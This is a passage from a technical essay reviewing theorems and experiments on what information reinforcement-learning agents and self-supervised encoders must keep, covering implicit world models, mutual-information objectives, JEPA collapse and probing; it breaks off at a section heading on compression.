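The 2025 paper concerns new goals in a single environment, which is a Markov decision process without a reward. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and can eventually get from any state to any other.

The goals are instructions built from simple steps, such as "eventually reach state s" or "be in state s at the next time step". An instruction can chain steps in order and offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out a sequence of repairs or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest chain.

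Richens and colleagues define a competent agent by two numbers, a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability that any policy could reach).

With δ = 0 the agent is optimal, and with δ = 1 the condition requires nothing. The condition restricts only the agent's performance, not its architecture or training.

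They then give an algorithm that recovers the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent by having it choose between goals. Suppose we want to know p, the probability that pushing a stiff door opens it. We offer the agent two goals. Both involve going to the door and pushing it ten times, returning after each attempt, but the first requires the door to open at most r times and the second requires it to open more than r times. The agent's actions reveal which goal it has chosen. We repeat this for r = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

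If p is 0.3, the door opens more than twice in ten attempts with probability 0.62, and more than three times with probability 0.35. An optimal agent therefore prefers "more than r" up to r = 2 and switches to "at most r" at r = 3. A switch at r = 3 implies that p lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a hundred attempts, the switch comes at r = 30 and narrows the range to about 0.296 to 0.306. To make these choices correctly, the agent must have information that determines p to this precision, even though it has never stated a probability.

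An imperfect agent blurs the switch. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose the worse goal whenever its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. In the ten-push example, this allows either choice at r = 2 and r = 3, but not at r = 1 or r = 4, where one goal is more than five times as likely to succeed as the other. The general bound on the error of the recovered probability p̂ is

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

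When p = 0.5, goals of depth 51 guarantee an error of at most 0.1 for an optimal agent. For an agent with a failure rate of 90%, the same guarantee requires goals of depth 501. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its failure rate stays the same on very long goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. With p = 0.01, δ = 0 and n = 51, the permitted error is about 0.02, twice the event's probability. An agent can meet the competence condition without learning that the event is possible.

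At n = 1 the bound is infinite, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could improve on it. Even if an agent is optimal for every goal about its next state, its policy can't be used to set limits on any transition probability. Suppose one button opens a door with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. To choose well, the agent only has to know that the first button is better, and it would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.02. Longer goals reveal the actual values because the agent must choose between different kinds of plan, such as aiming for many openings or for few.

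The paper also reports a test of a simplified version of the algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The average error of the recovered model still fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance is enough to recover a model in small environments, though the experiment doesn't show whether that holds for large networks.

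The theorem has two limits when applied to brittle representations. It covers only fully observed environments, so it doesn't establish what an agent must remember about things it can no longer see. It also shows only that the model is contained in the policy as a whole, meaning everything the agent would do for every history and goal. A network may hold that knowledge in its weights without including it in the code Z that it computes for any one observation.

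### When memory must tell environments apart

Yamin and colleagues directly study the memory of an agent that faces one of several environments and doesn't know which. The agent computes a memory M from what it has seen and done, then chooses its action based only on M and the current goal.

The theorem applies to pairs of environments that share a bottleneck, a state that any near-optimal policy reaches with at least probability ρ. At the bottleneck, the good actions in one environment must be different from the good actions in the other, and each must be worth at least g more than any alternative. Suppose a policy's expected return is within ε of the best possible in both environments, and that it reaches the bottleneck at time t in one and t′ in the other. Then the distributions of M at the bottleneck differ by at least

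1 − ε/(ργᵗg) − ε/(ργᵗ′g),

where the difference is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

The proof bounds how often the agent can choose wrongly at the bottleneck. A wrong action there loses at least g, discounted by γᵗ, and the agent reaches the bottleneck with probability at least ρ. Since its total loss is at most ε, it can choose wrongly there at most a fraction ε/(ργᵗg) of the time. Its actions there must therefore differ between the environments, and because the goal is the same, the difference can only come from M. Suppose the agent always reaches the bottleneck, discounting has reduced rewards there to 90% of their value, the right action is worth 0.5 more than the wrong one, and the policy is within 0.045 of optimal. The agent can then choose wrongly at most 10% of the time in each environment, so the memories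 must differ by at least 0.8.

Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork. The goal specifies which arm the agent should reach, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. They trained several agents with eight random seeds each. They then trained a probe to predict from each agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped, and a decoder to predict the next position at the fork.

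| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy after a first try at the fork | Decoder error (error when ignoring the agent's state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| sees the last three states and its actions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 (0.47) |
| recurrent network, states only | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 (0.46) |
| recurrent network, states and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 (0.48) |

The agent without memory scored below the 50% it would have got by always choosing the same arm, because it often stayed at the fork until time ran out. A memoryless agent that received a label for the controls succeeded every time. A recurrent network with the same label scored only 0.78, so the recurrent agents' remaining failures probably come from training difficulties rather than missing information.

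The experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't test its bound. An optimal policy for known controls passes the fork once, so the bound concerns the first visit. On that visit the agents can't yet know which controls apply, and the probe was at chance for all four. The theorem therefore implies that none of them can be near-optimal by its standard, since each has to spend a few steps finding out. Their memories separated only after they had tried an arm and come back.

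Another theorem in the paper concerns a family of probe goals whose values depend only on the next state. If a memory contains enough to estimate all these values accurately, a decoder can recover the local transition probabilities from it. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the value of "be in state s at the next step" is the probability of s. But the theorem describes how training on many reward-like targets could produce a memory that contains a model of the next step, if it can be used to answer enough narrow questions about that step.

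### How much one reward requires

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much information about the environment an agent's policy must contain when it is optimal for only one reward. The environment has n states and m actions, the agent sees the current state, and the reward depends on the state and is not the same in every state. If an observer initially considers every possible table of transition probabilities equally likely, learning the optimal policy gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

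The proof uses a symmetry between environments. A policy assigns one of m actions to each of n states, so there are mⁿ policies, and in almost every environment exactly one of them is optimal. If the best action in some state is "left", swapping the effects of "left" and "right" in that state makes "right" the best action there and leaves the rest of the optimal policy unchanged. Such swaps pair up environments one to one, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of them. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, which gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. Harwood and colleagues prove this for agents that maximize discounted reward, total reward over a finite time, or average reward over an unlimited time.

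With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries about 46 bits. The transition table has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy carries about a fortieth of a bit per probability. Most of the table remains unknown because the policy shows which action is best in each state, but not by how much or what the other actions do. In an environment with two states, one of them rewarded, and two actions, the optimal policy always takes the action more likely to lead to the rewarded state. Seeing the policy gives an observer one comparison for each state, 2 bits in total, but none of the four probabilities. Richens and colleagues can recover the probabilities only because their agent must succeed at a family of goals.

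The formula n log₂ m counts information that the policy as a whole holds about the environment's rules, so it does not set a minimum for the representation of the current state. That representation needs only to determine the action, which takes at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits in this example, although identifying the state would take log₂ 20 = 4.3. The weights can hold the rest. The theorem also says little about irrelevant variables, the case that matters most for brittleness, because almost none of the environments it covers has one. The colour of the walls is irrelevant only if a room with blue walls and a room with white walls have exactly matching transition probabilities, and such exact matches make up a zero share of all possible tables.

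### Whether success requires an auxiliary loss

Each of these theorems starts from an agent that already succeeds and derives what information it contains. None of them involves a training objective, so they don't imply that an auxiliary loss is necessary to put the information there. Training on many goals might be enough. In the game where the screen goes dark, for example, reward alone penalises a memory that lacks either bit, as long as training includes both rewards. Richens and colleagues suggest that capable agents could acquire implicit models in a similar way. Lowering regret on varied training tasks would force them to learn how the environment works, and they could then use that knowledge on tasks they never trained on.

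They also draw the stronger conclusion that the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods, which learn a policy without building an explicit model, and favours architectures that do build one. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because a model-free agent that learned to meet the competence condition would contain the model anyway. Using an explicit model or an auxiliary loss needs a different justification, such as learning from less experience or the difficulty of writing down enough goals in advance. With a prediction loss, every observation supplies a target, so nobody has to invent a task.

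*Convergence Towards World-Models*, an informal essay, argues that a single reward could have the same effect. Its reasoning is that a learning system doesn't know at first what its feedback depends on, so it does best to learn as many correlations in its environment as it can and then search them for the source of the reward. This is somewhat persuasive for early training, when the agent can't tell whether A or B matters, but it gives the agent no reason to keep B once A fully explains the reward. The argument also assumes that the system can store correlations before they prove useful, which reward errors alone don't train an encoder to do. The essay itself predicts that rules that pursue a proxy for the reward will become entrenched before the world-model is complete.

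An agent can hold an accurate model and still plan badly, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, so adding information to a representation doesn't guarantee success on new goals. The theorems also concern agents that succeed on a very wide range of goals. Harwood and colleagues find the goals in the 2025 proof unnatural because they amount to repeated trials of individual transitions. A household robot that will only ever face a dozen errands needs only the distinctions those errands depend on, which may be far fewer than a full model contains. It needs fewer still if it has time to retrain, because unlike the agents in the theorems, it doesn't have to succeed with the knowledge it already has.

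### Looking again, and the cost of remembering

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that an agent doesn't need to represent the world, because the world is its own best model. In his view, intelligent behaviour could emerge from a continual loop of perception and action. Richens and colleagues grant that the success of model-free agents across many tasks has largely supported this view, but they also cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models.

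Brooks's argument is strongest for facts that the agent can check whenever it needs them. If B is always on the screen and the encoder isn't frozen, a policy can learn to read B when the reward changes, so storing it beforehand has no benefit. Wentworth excludes this case by removing the observation before the game begins. Looking again is less useful for learning the consequences of actions. A robot looking at a vase on a shelf can't see what would happen if it pushed the vase off. It must either know already or find out by trying, and a theorem about agents that succeed without practice rules out trying.

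Retaining more can also make an agent with limited capacity worse at its present task. Turner, Arumugam and colleagues at Princeton (2025) study this in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, using rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that covers lossy compression. Their agent can hold at most R bits of information about the current state. D(R) is the smallest average divergence from the optimal policy that is possible within that limit, and a task's complexity is the smallest R at which D(R) reaches zero. In a corridor where every reward lies to the right, the agent needs 0 bits because it always moves right. If there are rewards at both ends, it needs 1 bit to know when to turn round.

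They prove that the loss in expected return is at most √D(R) / (√2(1 − γ)²). This bound is very loose for patient agents. With γ = 0.99 and rewards no higher than 1, the bound for a divergence of only 0.01 is about 700, although the total return can't exceed 100.

The simulations are more informative. An agent started in the middle of a 3 × 3 grid, with a goal in one of two places. When one goal was easier to reach or more frequent, agents with little capacity tended to specialise in it. When the two were equally attainable, they moved towards each with probability one half. How much performance fell as capacity shrank also depended on where the goals were. With goals on opposite edges, 1 bit was almost enough for optimal behaviour, but performance was much worse with any less. With goals in adjacent corners, optimal behaviour required more information in total, but compression reduced performance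 less because some of the same moves served both goals.

In the three-bit world, retaining information about B can lower the reward on A if the memory can take only two values. An agent that stores A earns 1 when the reward is for A and 0.5 when it is for B. If it instead records whether A and B are both 0, it can earn 0.75 on either. When the two rewards are equally likely, both codes average 0.75. When A is the target 70% of the time, storing A averages 0.85, while the other code still averages 0.75. With room for four values, the agent can store both bits and earn 1 on either reward, so the objection matters only when capacity is scarce.

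## Which training objectives guarantee a sufficient representation

Theorems about capable agents describe what such agents must know, but not how to train one. Other proofs start from a training objective and show what a code contains if it optimises that objective. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) make the most direct comparison of objectives in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* They count an objective as sufficient for a set of rewards only if every code that maximises it is sufficient for each reward in the set, because training could end at any of those codes. They test each code with Li and colleagues' Q\*-irrelevance rule, which requires states that the code merges to have the same optimal action values.

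Write Z for the code of the present frame X, a for the action, and Z′ for the code of the next frame. In idealised form, the main objectives that use no reward are

- reconstruction: minimise H(X|Z), the uncertainty about the frame that remains once the code is known;
- forward information: maximise I(Z′; Z, a), the information that the present code and the action give about the next code;
- state-only information: maximise I(Z′; Z), which is the same without the action;
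- inverse information: maximise I(a; Z′|Z), the information that the next code adds about which action the agent took;
- self-prediction: minimise H(Z′|Z, a), the uncertainty about the next code.

Rakelly and colleagues analyse the forward, state-only and inverse objectives. All five objectives are easy to calculate by hand in the three-bit world, where A and B persist and N is redrawn at every step. The values below are in bits, for data from an agent acting at random.

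| The code keeps | Reconstruction (lower is better) | Forward (higher) | State-only (higher) | Inverse (higher) | Self-prediction (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and N | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Only reconstruction has a single best code, the one that keeps all three bits. Maximizing forward or state-only information requires keeping A and B, but keeping N makes no difference. Inverse information is zero for every code because actions don't change the bits, so an empty code does as well as any other. An empty code also satisfies the self-prediction objective because it is perfectly predictable.

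### Forward information

Rakelly and colleagues prove that forward information is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state. They assume that the agent sees the full state S, and that the training data include every state and every action in it. The core of the proof has three steps:

1. The code is computed from the state, so I(Z′; Z, a) can't exceed I(S′; S, a). A code that copies the state reaches this limit, so every maximising code must reach it too.
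2. At the limit, the code and the action predict the next state as well as the full state and the action do. Two states with the same code therefore lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, whatever the agent does.
3. All later rewards depend on the next state and what follows it. The two states therefore have the same action values under any such reward.

The guarantee holds even for rewards not yet specified, but it requires the code to keep everything that can be predicted, including objects beside the road that never matter to a driver. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that no code can support every policy with less information than the smallest code that maximises forward information.

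### What goes wrong without the action

Leaving the action out of the formula removes the guarantee. The counterexample has four states. From both s₀ and s₃, the agent moves to s₁ or s₂ depending on its action, but the actions have opposite effects in s₀ and s₃. From s₁ and s₂, it moves back to s₀ or s₃. Only s₂ gives a reward.

Under random actions, the full state gives 1 bit of state-only information, because uncertainty about the next state falls from 2 bits to 1 once the present state is known. Merging s₀ with s₃ lowers these uncertainties to 1.5 bits and 0.5 bits, so the difference is still 1 bit and the merged code maximises the objective. But an agent that can't distinguish s₀ from s₃ can't determine which action leads to the reward, and its return is half the optimum. Forward information does reflect the loss, falling from 2 bits to 1 when the states are merged.

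The example depends on how the data were gathered. If the agent's policy and the environment are both deterministic, the current state determines the next one, and Rakelly and colleagues note that state-only information is then sufficient.

### What goes wrong with inverse information

Predicting the action has the advantage of dropping scenery the agent can't affect, but it can also drop things that determine what the agent should do. *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?* (Rakelly, 2022) gives the example of a car that approaches a traffic light and can stop or go. If the code merges "red light ahead" with "green light ahead", the next state still shows whether the car stopped, so the action remains fully identifiable and the objective stays at its maximum. However, the code no longer includes the color of the light, which is needed to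 decide whether to stop.

Training the code to predict the present reward as well doesn't help, because the reward is the same in both states until the car acts. Predicting the reward that follows each action would separate red from green here, but not if the light's colour affected the reward only several steps later.

### The catcher experiment

Rakelly and colleagues tested the three objectives on *catcher*, a simple video game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They collected 50,000 transitions from random play, trained an image encoder on each objective, and froze it. They then trained an agent on the encoder's output, with five runs per condition.

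With the inverse code, agents learned more slowly and reached a lower return. A decoder trained to locate the fruit from that code had a high error, as expected if the encoder had dropped an object that the paddle can't influence. In a second version of the game, the paddle was a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action set the gripper open or closed, so its current setting gave no information about its next one. A decoder using the state-only code did about as well as chance at telling whether the gripper was open, and the best strategy available with that code was to move under the fruit and open or close at random. In both games, the forward code worked at least as well as training the whole network on reward.

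Of the two failures, the state-only encoder's is better evidence that training can produce an insufficient representation when the objective allows one, because that encoder lost the gripper with no added bottleneck. For the inverse objective, the researchers added an information bottleneck, tuned to be as strong as possible without harming action prediction, because the encoder could otherwise have kept the whole image. That result shows what the objective permits when a separate constraint forces the encoder to compress.

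To test other explanations, Rakelly and colleagues collected the data with an optimal policy instead of a random one, but the inverse code still performed poorly. When they trained heads directly on nearly optimal action values, the insufficient codes still performed worse than the sufficient ones, although the average error in the values was about the same for all the codes. They suggest that small errors in a few states were enough to change the agent's actions. A low average prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a code is sufficient.

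### A new reward for matching N

The forward theorem covers rewards that depend on the state alone. Every reward so far in the three-bit world compares the action with a bit, so the theorem does not strictly cover any of them. The forward code still supports the rewards for A and B, because both bits persist and are therefore needed for prediction.

Suppose a new reward is 1 when the action equals N and 0 otherwise. The code that keeps only A and B still maximises forward information, but an agent using this code frozen gets an average reward of 0.5, while an agent with the full code gets 1. If the reward depended on N alone, dropping N would do no harm, because the agent can't predict or influence its next value. But when the reward compares N with the action, the agent needs the current value of N to choose its current action, though not later ones. Rakelly and colleagues acknowledge this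 kind of case in a footnote.

Maximizing forward information would preserve N if matching N had a visible consequence. Suppose that each frame also shows a light, which is on if the previous action matched N. N and the action together now determine part of the next frame, so the maximum forward information rises from 2 bits to 3, and only codes that keep N reach it. But the light has to be present during training. Prediction does not ensure that a code keeps information that is useful only immediately and whose use has no visible effect.

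### Reconstruction and the case against it

A code that reconstructs the frame perfectly supports every one of these rewards, including the one for N, because it merges no two frames. This is no longer guaranteed once reconstruction is imperfect. Rakelly similarly conjectures that a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a noisy code and rebuilds it, learns a sufficient representation if its distortion is zero but may not otherwise. With a small code, the network minimizes squared pixel error by keeping whatever accounts for most of the variation in the image. If a background contributes 100 units of variance and a ball contributes 1, a code with room for only one of them should keep the background.

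Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, gives a formal version of the complaint. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a network that predicts the representation of a missing or future input instead of the input itself, and Huang's variational version predicts a probability distribution over that representation. The proof divides an observation into a signal s, which helps predict the future target, and a nuisance n, which adds nothing once s is known. The reconstruction objective splits into

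log p(s,n|Z) = log p(s|Z) + log p(n|s,Z).

A code that drops the nuisance n scores worse on the second term of the reconstruction loss, so minimizing that loss requires encoding n. In latent prediction, n adds no information about the target once s is known, so a code containing only s reaches the same optimal loss as one containing both.

The algebra is correct, but Huang draws a wider conclusion from a related argument, that models which predict future pixels must also use capacity to encode noise. This doesn't follow if the noise N is redrawn at each step. No present code holds information about the next N, so 1 bit of uncertainty about the next frame remains whether or not the code includes the current N. Predicting future pixels instead of reconstructing present ones therefore removes the need to encode this noise, without replacing pixels with latents.

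### The constant code

Unlike pixel prediction, latent prediction can collapse, meaning that the encoder gives every frame the same code. Because the network produces its own targets, the next code is then perfectly predictable and the loss is zero.

A common remedy is the stopped gradient. Training still compares the network's prediction with the next code, but it treats that code as a constant and adjusts only the side that makes the prediction. Training therefore doesn't directly reward the encoder for making its targets easier to predict. A slow target network has a similar effect. It is a second copy of the encoder that computes the targets, and its weights θ′ trail behind the trained weights θ by an update such as θ′ ← 0.99θ′ + 0.01θ.

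A one-number code illustrates the mechanism. Let x be a persistent bit with value +1 or −1, let the code be wx, and let the predictor multiply the code by p. The squared error is (pw − w)². Training starts at w = 0.5 and p = 0 and takes very small steps.

- If the gradient flows through both sides, w² − (p − 1)² stays at its starting value of −0.75. The predictor can't reach p = 1, where it would be correct, and w shrinks to zero. The code has collapsed.
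- If the gradient stops at the target, w² − p² stays at 0.25 instead. The predictor reaches p = 1 and w grows to about 1.12, so the code keeps the bit.

The constant code still has zero loss in the second case. Stopping the gradient changes the path of training but not the set of minima, and some starting points, such as w = 0.5 and p = −0.6, still lead to collapse. Other methods change the objective itself, either by penalising codes that vary too little across a batch of inputs or by adding a contrastive loss, in which a constant code can't be used to distinguish the true future from false ones.

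Huang presents a theorem that a collapsed encoder can't be a global optimum of the variational objective, and concludes that the objective prevents collapse without stopped gradients or slow targets. The theorem assumes that the targets differ between inputs. But the target encoder is a slow copy of the encoder, so if the encoder collapses, the target encoder does too, and the assumption fails. The objective also includes a penalty that pulls each target's distribution towards one fixed reference distribution. That penalty is lowest when all inputs have the same target distribution, so it can't make the targets differ.

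Avoiding collapse is also a much weaker property than sufficiency. A code that stores A and drops B isn't constant and predicts its own future perfectly, but it isn't sufficient.

### Whether "need not" means "will not"

Huang proves that latent prediction need not encode the nuisance, N. The code with N and the code without it do equally well on the objective, so the proof doesn't show which one training will produce.

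The one-number example suggests that N may stay in the code. Suppose x is now redrawn at every step, starting again from w = 0.5 and p = 0, with the gradient stopped. The best prediction is zero, which the predictor already makes, so neither w nor p receives any error signal and N stays at its starting strength. If p starts at 0.3, training reduces w only to 0.4. Removing N completely would take something more, such as a penalty on large weights.

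Huang reports a test with linear networks. Each observation had 20 numbers, which mixed a four-number signal with a four-number distractor. Each network had a code of four numbers. The scores below show how well linear probes recovered the signal and the distractor on test data at the highest noise setting. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than guessing the mean.

| Model | Signal | Distractor |
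|---|---|---|
| variational autoencoder (rebuilds the present observation) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| next-observation predictor | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| deterministic JEPA | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| variational JEPA | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The latent predictors clearly did better, though they still encoded some of the distractor. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the probes read the autoencoder's present code but the JEPAs' predictions of the next one. The test also departs from the theorem it was meant to illustrate. The proof requires a nuisance with no bearing on the future target, but this distractor was predictable, since each value kept nine-tenths of the previous one. The latent predictors more likely did better because the signal was even more predictable. It rotated steadily with little noise, and a code limited to four numbers works best when it holds the four most predictable ones.

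If so, latent prediction should fail when the nuisance is the more predictable part of the input. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) reports this pattern in a task where the representation had to capture the position of a moving dot. The JEPA-based methods worked when background noise changed on every frame and failed when it stayed fixed, while reconstruction still worked with fixed noise up to a fairly high level. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) finds the same weakness in contrastive prediction. It explains that fixed noise distinguishes recordings because it differs between them, and is easy to predict because it stays the same within each one.

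*H-JEPA* (2026) objects that the 2022 argument shows only that an encoder that copies fixed noise can reach zero loss, not that the objective favors such an encoder. Huang's proof has the same gap in the opposite direction. The failures in experiments suggest that training can produce an encoder that copies noise, but they don't show that it always will. A network with enough capacity could keep both the dot and the background.

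The proposed repairs can fail to preserve useful information, as the three-bit world shows. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* draws the false futures from the same recording as the true one, so a fixed background no longer helps to tell them apart. But A and B are also fixed within an episode, so they would not help either, and the code could drop both. *H-JEPA* adds an inverse-dynamics loss, which in this world does not train the code to keep any information. Both repairs rely on useful information changing during an episode or responding to the agent.

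### Information states

Adding the reward to self-prediction restores a guarantee, though a narrower one. In control theory, an information state is a summary of the past that is enough for choosing optimal actions. A code Z of the agent's history h is an information state for a given reward if, for each action a,

- the expected reward is the same given Z and a as it is given h and a;
- the distribution of the next code Z′ is the same given Z and a as it is given h and a.

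The proof works backwards from the end of an episode. At the last step, the value of each action is its expected reward, which the code determines. One step earlier, the value is the expected reward plus the expected best value at the next step, and the code determines both the expected reward and the probability of each next code. The same argument applies to every earlier step. Subramanian and colleagues developed an approximate version in 2022, in which small errors in predicting the reward and the next code cause only a limited loss in value. In 2024, Ni and colleagues used the same conditions to connect many self-predictive methods in reinforcement learning.

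The second condition requires earlier codes to keep information that is needed to predict later rewards. Suppose a coloured sign at the start of a corridor shows which door at the far end leads to a reward. At the doors, the code must contain the colour to predict the reward. One step earlier, it must contain the colour to predict the code at the doors, and so on back to the sign. If the code only had to predict the next reward, it could omit the colour in the middle of the corridor. The two conditions also don't require the full state to be visible, which is an advantage over the forward theorem.

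However, they don't guarantee that a code keeps any information beyond what the given reward requires. Like model irrelevance, they allow a code for the reward on A to discard B, so adding a self-predictive loss to reward training doesn't guarantee that the code will keep B. It may keep B in practice, because a stopped gradient strengthened a persistent bit in the one-number example, but this depends on the starting weights and how training proceeds.

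Huang presents JEPA codes as information states learned without rewards, and notes that planning requires a cost that can be computed from the code. Sufficiency depends mostly on this requirement, because a constant code also predicts its own future, but no reward that varies with the state can be computed from it.

### Many rewards, or deliberately few

The direct way to protect B is to add a head for a reward that depends on it. A code that predicts the optimal action values for several rewards must keep every distinction that affects any of those values, but it can still drop N if none of the rewards depends on N.

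Successor features extend this to rewards that can be built from a chosen list of features. Let φ be a list of quantities measured at each step, and let

ψ(s,a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

be their expected discounted totals after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a fixed policy. If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = w·φ, its action values under that policy are w·ψ. With "the action matches A" and "the action matches B" as features, a new reward that pays 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second needs no new predictions, only new weights.

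A reward for matching whether A and B differ isn't a weighted sum of these two features, so the old predictions can't be used to evaluate it. The code behind them still holds both bits, so a new head could learn the task. Neither the predictions nor the code would be enough for a reward for matching N, because no feature involved N. The predictions are also specific to one policy, and two states with the same ψ under that policy may have different ψ under another. With successor features, the designer therefore has to choose features instead of foreseeing rewards, which is somewhat easier.

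Value equivalence, which Grimm and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a standard for world models that goes the other way and discards information on purpose. A model is value-equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of value functions v, if

E[r + γv(s′)]

is the same in the model as in the environment, for every state, every policy and every v in the sets. The model need not predict observations, or even the right next states. Suppose that an action leads with equal chance to a room worth 0 or a room worth 2. A model in which it always leads to a room worth 1 gives the correct value. If the reward changes so that the second room is worth 6, the action is worth 3, and a model that still predicts a room worth 1 is wrong.

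The argument for value equivalence is that a model too small to represent everything should represent what affects planning. MuZero, a game-playing agent that plans with a learned model, takes a similar approach. It learns latent dynamics without reconstructing observations and, as Huang notes, relies on predictions of value and policy. In the three-bit world with a reward for A, a model that tracks only A is value-equivalent for all functions of A. If a function that depends on B is added to the set, the model must track B too. As the sets grow, fewer models qualify, so predicting many rewards is the same kind of requirement as value equivalence, but with larger sets. Small sets have no disadvantage for an agent that will only ever have one reward.

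### Sufficient for observations, for values and for actions

Even for one fixed reward, a representation can be sufficient for predicting the optimal value V\* but not for choosing actions. When the reward in the three-bit world is for matching A, an optimal agent earns 1 at every step, whatever the frame shows. V\* is therefore the same in every state, and a representation that carries no information can predict it perfectly. Choosing the right action, or predicting the value of each action, still requires knowing A.

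Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, study this gap for agents that receive a goal as part of their input. Their simplest example is a number line on which the agent at s can step left or right and loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal g. The optimal value depends only on the distance d = |s − g|:

V\*(s,g) = −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ).

A code that stores only the distance to the goal is therefore enough to predict value perfectly. But the code is the same for a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right, so a policy that receives only this code can't distinguish them.

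They call a code value-sufficient if the goal adds no information about V\* once the state and the code are known, and action-sufficient if the goal adds none about the optimal action. For a value-sufficient code, the missing action information is

I(a; g|s, V) − I(a; Z|s, V).

The first term is the information the goal gives about the action beyond what the value gives, and the second is how much of that information the code supplies. On the number line, with goals at s + 1 and s − 1 equally likely, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0 for the distance code. This doesn't contradict Rakelly and colleagues, because their standard uses Q\*, and a code that predicts the separate values of "left" and "right" determines which action is better.

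The problem also appeared in a simulated robot task with cubes. Hyeon and colleagues gave low-level policies correct intermediate goals in encoded form. Policies using a frozen code from value training succeeded much less often than those using a code trained on the actions. The learned values rose fairly consistently along successful paths, so a badly trained value function is an unlikely cause. Training on actions can also lose information. In the grid world where moving right is always best, for example, an action-sufficient code can leave out the distance to the reward.

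Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, instead distinguish observation sufficiency from control sufficiency, for environments with a hidden context C that stays fixed during an episode, such as the weight of a robot's load. The agent has to infer C from a window O of early experience. A code Z is observation-sufficient if I(C;Z) = I(C;O), meaning that it keeps all the information O contains about C. It can discard the rest of O, so this standard is weaker than reconstruction. Weak control sufficiency requires that some policy using Z can match the return of an agent that knows C. Strong control sufficiency requires the optimal action values given Z to equal those in every context that is possible given Z.

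A representation that keeps everything in the window may still be insufficient for control, because the window itself may lack information the agent needs. In their example, one of two actions gives a reward of +1 and the other −1, depending on the context. If an agent can correctly identify the context from the window 80% of the time, the best average return with any encoder is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 1 for an agent that knows the context.

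Gu and colleagues also claim the converse, that strong control sufficiency implies observation sufficiency. Their proof assumes that any two contexts differ in some optimal action value, which is not always true. For example, the hidden context might determine whether a lamp blinks, where the lamp has no effect on any reward. The optimal action values are then the same in both contexts, so a code that omits the lamp satisfies strong control sufficiency even though it has lost information about the context that the window reveals. The implication holds only if every difference between contexts already affects the reward, and this condition fails for a variable like B, which no reward has yet made useful.

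## Measurements of what trained networks discard

To test whether a trained network has discarded a variable that its objective doesn't require, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts the variable from the network's frozen representation. Accurate predictions on new data show that the representation contains the variable, but a failed probe doesn't show that the variable is absent, because it may be encoded in a form that the probe can't decode.

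Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, turn this into a measurement. Their probe outputs probabilities, and the usable information that a code Z holds about a variable Y is

I_u(Z;Y) = H(Y) − L,

where L is the probe's average log loss on test data, in bits. Suppose Y is a fair coin toss, so H(Y) is 1 bit. A probe that is right 90% of the time and always claims 90% confidence has a loss of 0.47, so it finds 0.53 bits. A probe that is right 75% of the time but always claims 99% confidence has a loss of 1.67 and scores −0.67 bits, although its guesses are much better than chance.

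The expected loss can't fall below H(Y|Z), so usable information is a lower bound on mutual information, and a low score doesn't prove that the code has lost information about Y. Unlike mutual information, usable information can also rise from one layer to the next, because a later layer may put the same information in a form that is easier to read.

A successful probe can also be misread as showing that the network computed the variable. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call this the readout fallacy. A large enough probe can calculate the variable itself, even from a layer that merely copies its input. The fallacy matters less for brittleness, since a head trained on a later task could do the same calculation from the copied input.

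### The dispute over compression

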